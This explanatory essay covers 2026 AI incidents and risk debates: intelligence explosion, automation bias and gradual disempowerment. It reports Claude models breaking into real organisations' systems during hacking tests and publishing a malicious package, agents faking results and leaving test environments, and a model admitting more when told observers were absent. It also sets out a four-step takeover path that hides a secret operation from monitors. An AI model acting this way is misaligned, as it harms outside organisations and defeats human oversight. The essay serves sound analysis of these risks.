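In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests that one outside partner had built. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The cyber safeguards were also off. A search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other case as serious.

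In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic accepted this at first. In July it reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the exercise.

It changed its view after restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and altering the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

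Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. A driver who is late and decides that the traffic light was still amber reasons in much the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that it had reached real systems. This may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

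The company found no attempt to conceal evidence, no cooperation between agents and no aim beyond the assigned exercise. This differs from the Hugging Face attack. The finding about concealment needs qualifying, though, because when researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they said that outside observers wouldn't see its answers.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were correct, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems.

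A configuration error cannot explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Whether this is halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra of the testing group METR, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt, wrote that it felt more than halfway from the cases of cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In a typical earlier case, a single agent altered a test or found an answer file. In the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand agents worked together on elaborate projects that outlasted individual agents.

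Some readers took her to mean that a takeover might be only months away. She later added an explanation of the steps that would still have to follow:

1. Agents become larger in number, more cooperative, more ambitious and more deceptive by about as much again, and they set up a lasting, secret operation on an AI company's own computers.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into the group and weaken the systems that could expose it.
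3. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls the company and the development of future models.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which allows the group to seize power by force.

Cotra thinks the most advanced agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. This estimate applies only to that step and depends on her forecast of extremely rapid progress.

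There is no scale on which to measure "halfway". The remaining steps also differ in kind from cheating in a test, because they require agents that keep the same aim for months, pass it on to their successors and set out to fool people. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and as far as anyone knows they had no plans for afterwards. Some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others. Agents that valued survival for its own sake would not do this, though it is compatible with the instrumental argument, in which survival is useful only as a means. Cotra could fairly reply that a group is more worrying if its members sacrifice themselves for a shared project.

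Other interpretations attribute the agents' behavior mostly to the test conditions. The agents were allowed to do a very large amount of reasoning, their tasks may have had no solution, and they had rarely been rewarded for giving up. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The computer scientist Cal Newport accuses the people who ran the test of negligence.

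These findings make the incident a poor guide to what ChatGPT will do for an ordinary customer, but they don't show that it was a freak event. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. Ordinary work also includes many tasks that turn out to be impossible because a file is missing or a program doesn't work. A hundredfold reduction is large, but running a hundred times as many agents would cancel it out.

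OpenAI blames training as well as the conditions. It found that a training run that contributed to the research model had increasingly rewarded similar kinds of cheating. Cotra told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if the motives stay the same, because more capable agents will find the remaining holes.

Different models behaved differently under the same conditions in Anthropic's simulation, where the rate of harmful behaviour fell from about 80% in one model to about 30% in its successors. So what a model has learned must matter as well as the conditions. Developers can change what a model learns, although neither company can yet say that it has removed the problem.

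Cotra's forecast therefore depends on whether agents will acquire aims that outlast their tasks. Companies might give them such aims deliberately, because they want agents that can work on a project for months. An agent told to spend a year improving the company's models would have a lasting goal, thousands of potential collaborators and legitimate access to the next model.

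## A sudden jump in capability

An AI agent that improves its company's next model also improves the agents that will work on the model after that. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, AI might make years of progress in a few months, and people would face systems far more capable than the ones they had prepared for.

A sudden jump matters because people design their defences against the AI they know. Suppose a government spends two years developing tests to catch agents that lie about their work. The tests will probably still be useful if agents change little in that time, but if agents become far better at lying, the tests will pass systems they should have stopped. With most technologies, people would correct the tests and try again, but they might not get a second try if one of those systems could take control.

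Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. OpenAI learned a good deal about its agents from the Hugging Face attack, which did fairly little harm, and a jump could remove opportunities like that. Ord also notes that if a single misaligned AI did the AI research, it could deliberately corrupt every later model.

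MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the problem by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think or negotiate ten times faster to keep up, so the paper also describes the decade as a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice. Governments could shorten such delays in advance, but they can do much less about how long people take to understand something new.

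### From Good to *AI 2027*

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine much better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was "left far behind". Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but it doesn't establish how fast. If each improvement were much harder to find than the last, the machines might go on improving for a century without anything people would call an explosion.

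Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project might build an AI that could rewrite itself and go from below human level to far above it within weeks, or even hours. Hanson expected useful advances to come from many places. He thought AI developers would buy and copy each other's work, as other businesses do, so no project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. He did think change could be fast, and had argued from economic history that intelligent machines might let the world economy double every few weeks or months.

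In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on a jump. They argue that engineers can test and correct their safety methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work afterwards, when a serious failure would leave nobody to correct it. The book compares this to launching a space probe that nobody can reach to repair. Slow progress would give engineers more practice, but they would still have to rely on methods they had tested only on weaker AIs. A jump makes the problem worse because the last system they tested safely may have little in common with the first one that could kill them.

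The argument is strongest if there is a sharp line between an AI that can't overpower society and one that can. But an AI might first be able to disable a company, then a power grid, and only much later a country. People could recover and learn from the smaller failures, unless AI improved too quickly for them to do so.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, gave the idea a timeline. It tells a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs as well as the best humans, and around the end of that year it has superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and keeps control of its systems, and another in which the systems wipe out humanity in 2030.

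The most important of these forecasts are not due yet, but readers can already check an earlier one. In the story, OpenBrain's older AI has doubled the pace at which the company improves its algorithms by January 2027, and a newer AI triples it. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the story ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). The comparison is rough, because the story's figures cover only algorithms, while METR's covers capabilities as a whole. The forecast still did respectably, given that many readers had dismissed it as science fiction and Kokotajlo had moved his own expectations back by several years in late 2025. But correctly forecasting a doubling is only weak evidence for the superintelligence that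 the story places a year later, because that depends on the acceleration continuing and growing.

### The arithmetic of an explosion

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces progress, and several researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then the speed of progress is

dA/dt = c × E^a × A^(1−b)

where c is a constant. The number a is the return to research effort: if the labour doubles, progress becomes 2^a times as fast. The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When b is high, each further percentage gain takes much more work than the last.

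Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives a growth rate proportional to A^(a−b). Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(a−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months and b is 1.

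| Return to research effort (a) | Length of each doubling, in months | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | About 23 months |
| 1.0 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 | About 47 months |

Progress accelerates when a is above b but slows down when a is below b, even if AI does all the research, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. So the claim that AI will improve AI isn't enough to predict an explosion. These times depend only on the difference between a and b, so an a of 0.9 and a b of 0.7 would also give 23 months.

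The top row is only seven months faster than steady progress, which is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. Most of its speed comes from the assumption that the first doubling takes six months. In this version of the equation, a 32-fold gain means that the same computers can run 32 times as many researchers of the same quality, not that the AI is 32 times as intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

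If the doubling times in the top row kept shrinking at the same rate, A would become infinite after about 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and takes the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop matching reality before then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites a precedent from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this kind of curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth began to slow within a decade of the forecast.

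Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put real estimates into the equation. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b, the averages from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three areas of AI research. They also assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of how fast software improves. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

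These inputs are uncertain. Chan and colleagues divide a by b to get a single number, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of them the 90% interval also includes values well below 1. A value of 1.40 for a is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually assume that the speed less than doubles, since researchers duplicate each other's work. Computing power grew rapidly during the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason the estimates may be too high, and it could explain the odd value of a. They also give reasons why the estimates may be too low, such as leaving out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

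### Chips, experiments and waiting

The equation assumes that research needs nothing besides researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, the computers could run 20 million AI researchers, though this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate also assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

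Twenty million AI researchers would soon run short of computing power, because they would have to test their ideas by training models, and the chips that run the researchers can't run experiments at the same time. More chips would help, but the factories that make them take years to build. If researchers must test each idea at close to the scale of the largest models, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If they can learn enough from small experiments, the shortage may not matter much. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle this.

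Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speed-up. Suppose AI does 90% of the research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The work still takes a tenth of the original time, so progress can be at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into the equation by separating gains that make AI cheaper to run from gains that let it do new tasks. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. In the long run, the slower of the two kinds of gain determines how fast research advances.

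Training time could also slow progress, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. In the top row of the table, the sixth doubling of software would take three months, so each later doubling would have to take less time than developers now need to train one model. They might avoid the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much improvement that could produce.

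Ord's paper is about this delay, which he calls the generation time. He shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. With a fixed delay, progress can still be faster than exponential. If three successive generations, each taking three months, improved AI by factors of 2, 4 and 8, the total gain would be 64-fold in nine months. So a minimum delay rules out the most extreme mathematical case, but progress could still be fast enough for a government to find it sudden.

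Physical tests, such as those on cells and patients, are slower still. That slowness protects people to some extent, since an AI can't build a new weapon as fast as it can write a program. But slow physical work can also delay their defenses. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

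### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI already does much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reports that AI wrote a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, grew from 1% to 26%. These figures measure activity, though, and a company can write far more code without making better models any sooner.

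METR tried to measure the effect on the rate of progress. Its staff spent about 11 weeks, from August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

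METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI but stressed that this estimate was uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before with AI's help, and would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before without it.

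In informal polls, employees with access to the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. If they are roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity doesn't carry through to the finished model. Experiments, training runs and the remaining human tasks could be holding the company back. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion.

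The estimate could be too high for other reasons. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* explains that the measured acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or another AI can grade, and may not extend to the messy tasks that make up most jobs. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

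Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on X that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much. METR takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, although they give it access to their models.

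Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but newspaper readers could easily take the announcement as proof that an intelligence explosion had begun.

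In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the warning came about four months late. At the present pace, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in four months as it used to make in eight.

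None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion yet. People still direct the research at Anthropic and mostly use AI as an assistant, whereas the equation describes AI that does all the work. Chan and colleagues also think the gains from automation are still too small to set off an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close.

Industry-wide evidence is mixed. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. In three, models that reason at length before answering showed a one-off improvement and then progressed about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch AI can't say that reasoning itself was responsible, because several things changed within the same few months, including how developers trained models and how much computing power the models used to answer.

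Industry totals can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so growth in the total sped up simply because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Capability charts that follow whichever company is ahead can have the same problem.

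### The gradualist case

Yann LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive gradually, not in a single event where someone discovers a secret and switches on a machine as intelligent as a person. Researchers would first build systems with roughly the intelligence of a cat, and they would add safeguards as the systems became more capable. On this view, misaligned AI would cause small accidents before it could cause large ones, and people would learn from the small ones. This argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, made by some sceptics such as Cal Newport, that nobody can build superintelligence.

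History mostly supports LeCun. Important inventions usually spread through many small improvements, and many fields have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The events of 2026 also fit his view fairly well. Agents broke into real companies long before they could have threatened a country, and developers changed their monitoring and training as a result.

One reply is that gradual progress can still be too fast for institutions. Chan and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before. At that pace, AI would go from tasks that take an expert a day to tasks that take four months in less than two years, even if no single release looked like a jump. If a legislature spent those two years on a law about AI agents, the agents would be far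 more capable by the time it passed.

Another reply is that gradual progress inside a company can reach everyone else as a jump, especially if the company keeps its best models to itself while they help with research. METR's estimate depended partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from one step up when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Companies could prevent this kind of surprise by reporting what their internal models can do, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring such reports.

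Gradualists can answer with LeCun's point that advances spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. They can also say that an exponential trend is predictable, so governments could prepare early for where it is heading. That predictability is a good reason to plan ahead but a weaker reason not to worry, because few governments have started planning.

### A jump in one field

The clearest jump of 2026 was in hacking. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better than its predecessors at attacking software. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

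The seven-month jump is real, but far smaller than the jump in stories where AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a weekend. It also probably wasn't the start of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much AI help, though it did not publish the details. A single increase in model size can also produce a one-off gain. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, from the tier below Mythos, was back on the old trend.

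A jump in one field gives an AI less power than a jump in all of them, since most takeover scenarios require it to be good at deception and strategy as well as hacking. Chan and colleagues think AI might become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. That would give society more time and a fairly specific warning about where to strengthen its defences.

AI research is the exception, because progress there can spread to other fields. This was Good's point about machines that design machines. But it would not spread evenly. Developers have improved AI fastest at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer at once and a model can learn from millions of its own attempts. An AI brilliant at AI research might find ways to learn biology or politics from very little evidence, or it might still need experiments and experience that it can't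 get any faster. The popular argument assumes that it would find such ways, but there is little evidence so far about whether it would.

### A lead over everyone else

Even if AI improved very fast in every field, one system or company wouldn't necessarily gain control, because the leading companies might all speed up together and none would have a large advantage. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one project would pull far ahead, and the evidence so far favors Hanson, who doubted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Dario Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind.

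An explosion could make those months matter more, and the equation gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose two companies follow the path in the top row of the table, one three months behind the other. Near the start, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. After five doublings it is about 1.8 times as good, and after ten, about three times. A rival with three times as many computers would still be level. With Chan and colleagues' faster figures, though, the leader's software would be about 22 times as good after ten doublings, a gap that would be much harder to make up.

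Both calculations assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, the rival could hire the leader's staff, study its products or steal its models, any of which would narrow the gap. The leader could widen it by keeping its best systems secret and using them to buy or build more computers.

An AI company far ahead of its competitors might still be much weaker than a state, which has an army, courts and control of the electricity supply. To turn better software into lasting control, the company would have to use it in the physical world before anyone responded, and that would involve slow steps such as building factories and recruiting people. The danger is greater if the leader in AI is itself a state, or works closely with one. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, most easily in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw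 this coming might threaten or attack it first.

Companies can also choose to go more slowly. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. Amodei called the delay substantial given how close the leading companies are, and said that no incident had prompted it. Six weeks would be too short to write a law or rebuild a power grid. A company that expected a three-month lead to become a 22-fold one would also find even that delay much harder to accept.

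## Arrogance and the handing over of control

Even without a sudden jump in AI capability, people could lose control by handing it over a little at a time. The popular explanation for why they might do this is arrogance, but people use the word to accuse different groups of different mistakes.

| Charge | What an accuser would have to show |
|---|---|
| The public assumes humans will always be on top | Most people believe this, and the belief stops them from taking precautions |
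| Developers assume they can control what they build | Developers are more confident than their evidence allows, and their methods will fail |
| People defer to machines that are usually right | People follow a machine even when they could have noticed that it was wrong, and they can't easily stop |
| People who predict superintelligence overrate their own work | AI will fall well short of the predictions, whatever the predictors' reasons for making them |

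### What the public and the developers believe

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten human survival, which doesn't fit the charge that the public is arrogant. Some people do say that humans belong in charge. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) quotes Maryland governor Wes Moore, who said God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". But Moore was saying who ought to rule, and giving a reason to resist a handover. A fairer complaint is that people worry about AI but don't make it a priority, which is closer to inattention than to arrogance.

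Developers don't sound confident either. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence, and that his colleague Samuel Marks said more senior employees are generally more worried. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and admits that the company's models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

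The remaining charge is that the companies keep building anyway. Each can argue that its rivals would carry on without it, perhaps less carefully. The arrogance, if there is any, lies in each company's belief that it is the right one to take the risk, which is roughly what Jacob Coxon meant by a "hubristic gamble". Developers have also been overconfident in smaller ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking tests that they wrongly believed were sealed off from the outside world.

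### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its bad advice. People can make either mistake without being arrogant. Someone who has found a navigation app right a hundred times has a decent reason to stop checking it, and will then take the wrong road the one time it is wrong.

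*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how far people would follow a chatbot that was often wrong. In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

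People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%).

The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible people were. Many people give the same wrong answers as the chatbot anyway, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The chatbot was slightly useful overall, since people who could use it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average. If they had treated it the same way whatever its record, it would have needed to be right only about 36% of the time to leave them no worse off. Shaw and Nave call uncritical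 acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", but they agree that deferring to a system with a better record than your own can be sensible.

People may not notice when handing control to AI stops being sensible. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right did no better. Participants mostly began by trusting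 the AI and became wary only when they saw it make mistakes.

Another warning sign may disappear if AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happened even though participants had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the study doesn't show how strong the effect would be with a more reliable system.

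These results matter for government because feedback there is often late or missing. A student can find out within seconds what the ball costs, while a finance minister who adopts an AI's budget may wait years to learn whether it was a good one. The minister will also never see what another budget would have done.

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice from an AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the rest.

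Studies of more realistic work are generally more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes that were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, although the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

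People clearly follow machines that are wrong, at least in short tasks where they have little at stake. How often they do this depends on the task and on whether anyone holds them responsible, so a society could reduce it.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Individual deference becomes more serious if companies and governments stop needing people at all. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account no AI has to seize power, or even want it. The argument goes roughly like this:

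1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people in more and more of these roles, including those that require judgement.
3. Institutions that replace people outcompete those that don't, so even reluctant ones follow.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to pay them, consult them or give way when they object.
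5. People who lose influence in one part of society find it harder to keep it elsewhere. Workers who lose their wages, for example, have less money to spend on political campaigns.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

If a government gets most of its money from taxes on wages, a general strike quickly cuts its income, so it has to listen to the strikers. A government funded mostly by a few highly automated companies can wait much longer. Several oil states are a partial comparison, since they live on oil revenue and give their citizens little say. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and pay taxes.

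Governments also pay attention to people for reasons other than needing them. They spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they mostly do without, because pensioners vote and because younger people care about their parents. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that dependence is part of what keeps institutions serving people. But these other reasons make the outcome less certain than a simple reading of their argument suggests.

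Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how commercial pressure could lead companies to hand control to AI in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, not OpenAI's. He imagines a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts, allocates the capital and runs the factories, all better than human competitors who also use AI. If people only slow such a company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. Ball thinks people might still do very well if the machines cared about them, but they might also lose all influence, or a few people might end up with nearly all the wealth and power.

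The biophysicist Gregory Stock suggests that people are already the machines' servants. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, he imagines a moderately clever AI that wants to put humanity to work without anyone noticing. It would get people to build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare earths, carry phones everywhere and connect AI to their weapons, all of which they already do. Samuel Butler made much the same complaint in 1863. But people build data centres because they expect to profit from them, and no AI planned it. People can also spend a great deal of time and money on machines, as drivers do on their cars, without being ruled by them.

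Stock's point about dependence is more useful. He imagines a century in which AI gradually takes over transport, factories, food preparation and heating, and then turns itself off everywhere at once. He doesn't expect this to happen, but an AI that people couldn't live without would have power over them even if it never attacked anyone.

### Whether people could take decisions back

The main objection to this argument is that people would keep the legal power to reverse the handover. Shareholders can dismiss managers, and parliaments can require a human to make certain decisions. A gradual handover would also leave time for several elections.

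Owners are the weaker protection, because those who act alone lose out to competitors. Suppose two retailers use AI without human review, and each makes 5 cents of profit per dollar of sales. If one brings back human review at a cost of 3 cents, its profit falls to 2. If its rival then cuts prices by 2 cents, the rival still makes 3, while the careful retailer has to match the cut and makes nothing. Its owners are entitled to insist on human review but can't afford it, unless the reviewers prevent mistakes that would cost more than the review itself.

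OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which is one reason it wants standards that apply to every developer. The pause is evidence that a company can take a decision back for a while, and that doing so alone hurts its ability to compete.

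A law requiring both retailers to use human reviewers would remove the disadvantage, so voters can solve a problem that individual owners can't. Voters also seem willing to obstruct the industry. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community. Much of that opposition is about electricity bills, which worried 77% of respondents, but a company that needs land and power has to deal with local voters whatever their reasons. National laws are harder because countries also compete, and opponents of a slowdown already argue that it would help China.

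Taking a decision back from AI also requires somebody who can still make it. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

The objection is therefore strong now, while institutions still need people and people can still do the work. It would be much weaker in a country that had spent 20 years automating its offices and army. Intervening would be easiest early on, but people have the least obvious reason to do it then, because each handover is small and the AI usually does the job better.

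### The quarrel of November 2026

In November 2026 AI executives argued in public about whether people should deliberately hand over decisions to AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than they are. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake, but he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

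Other executives had already spoken out against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

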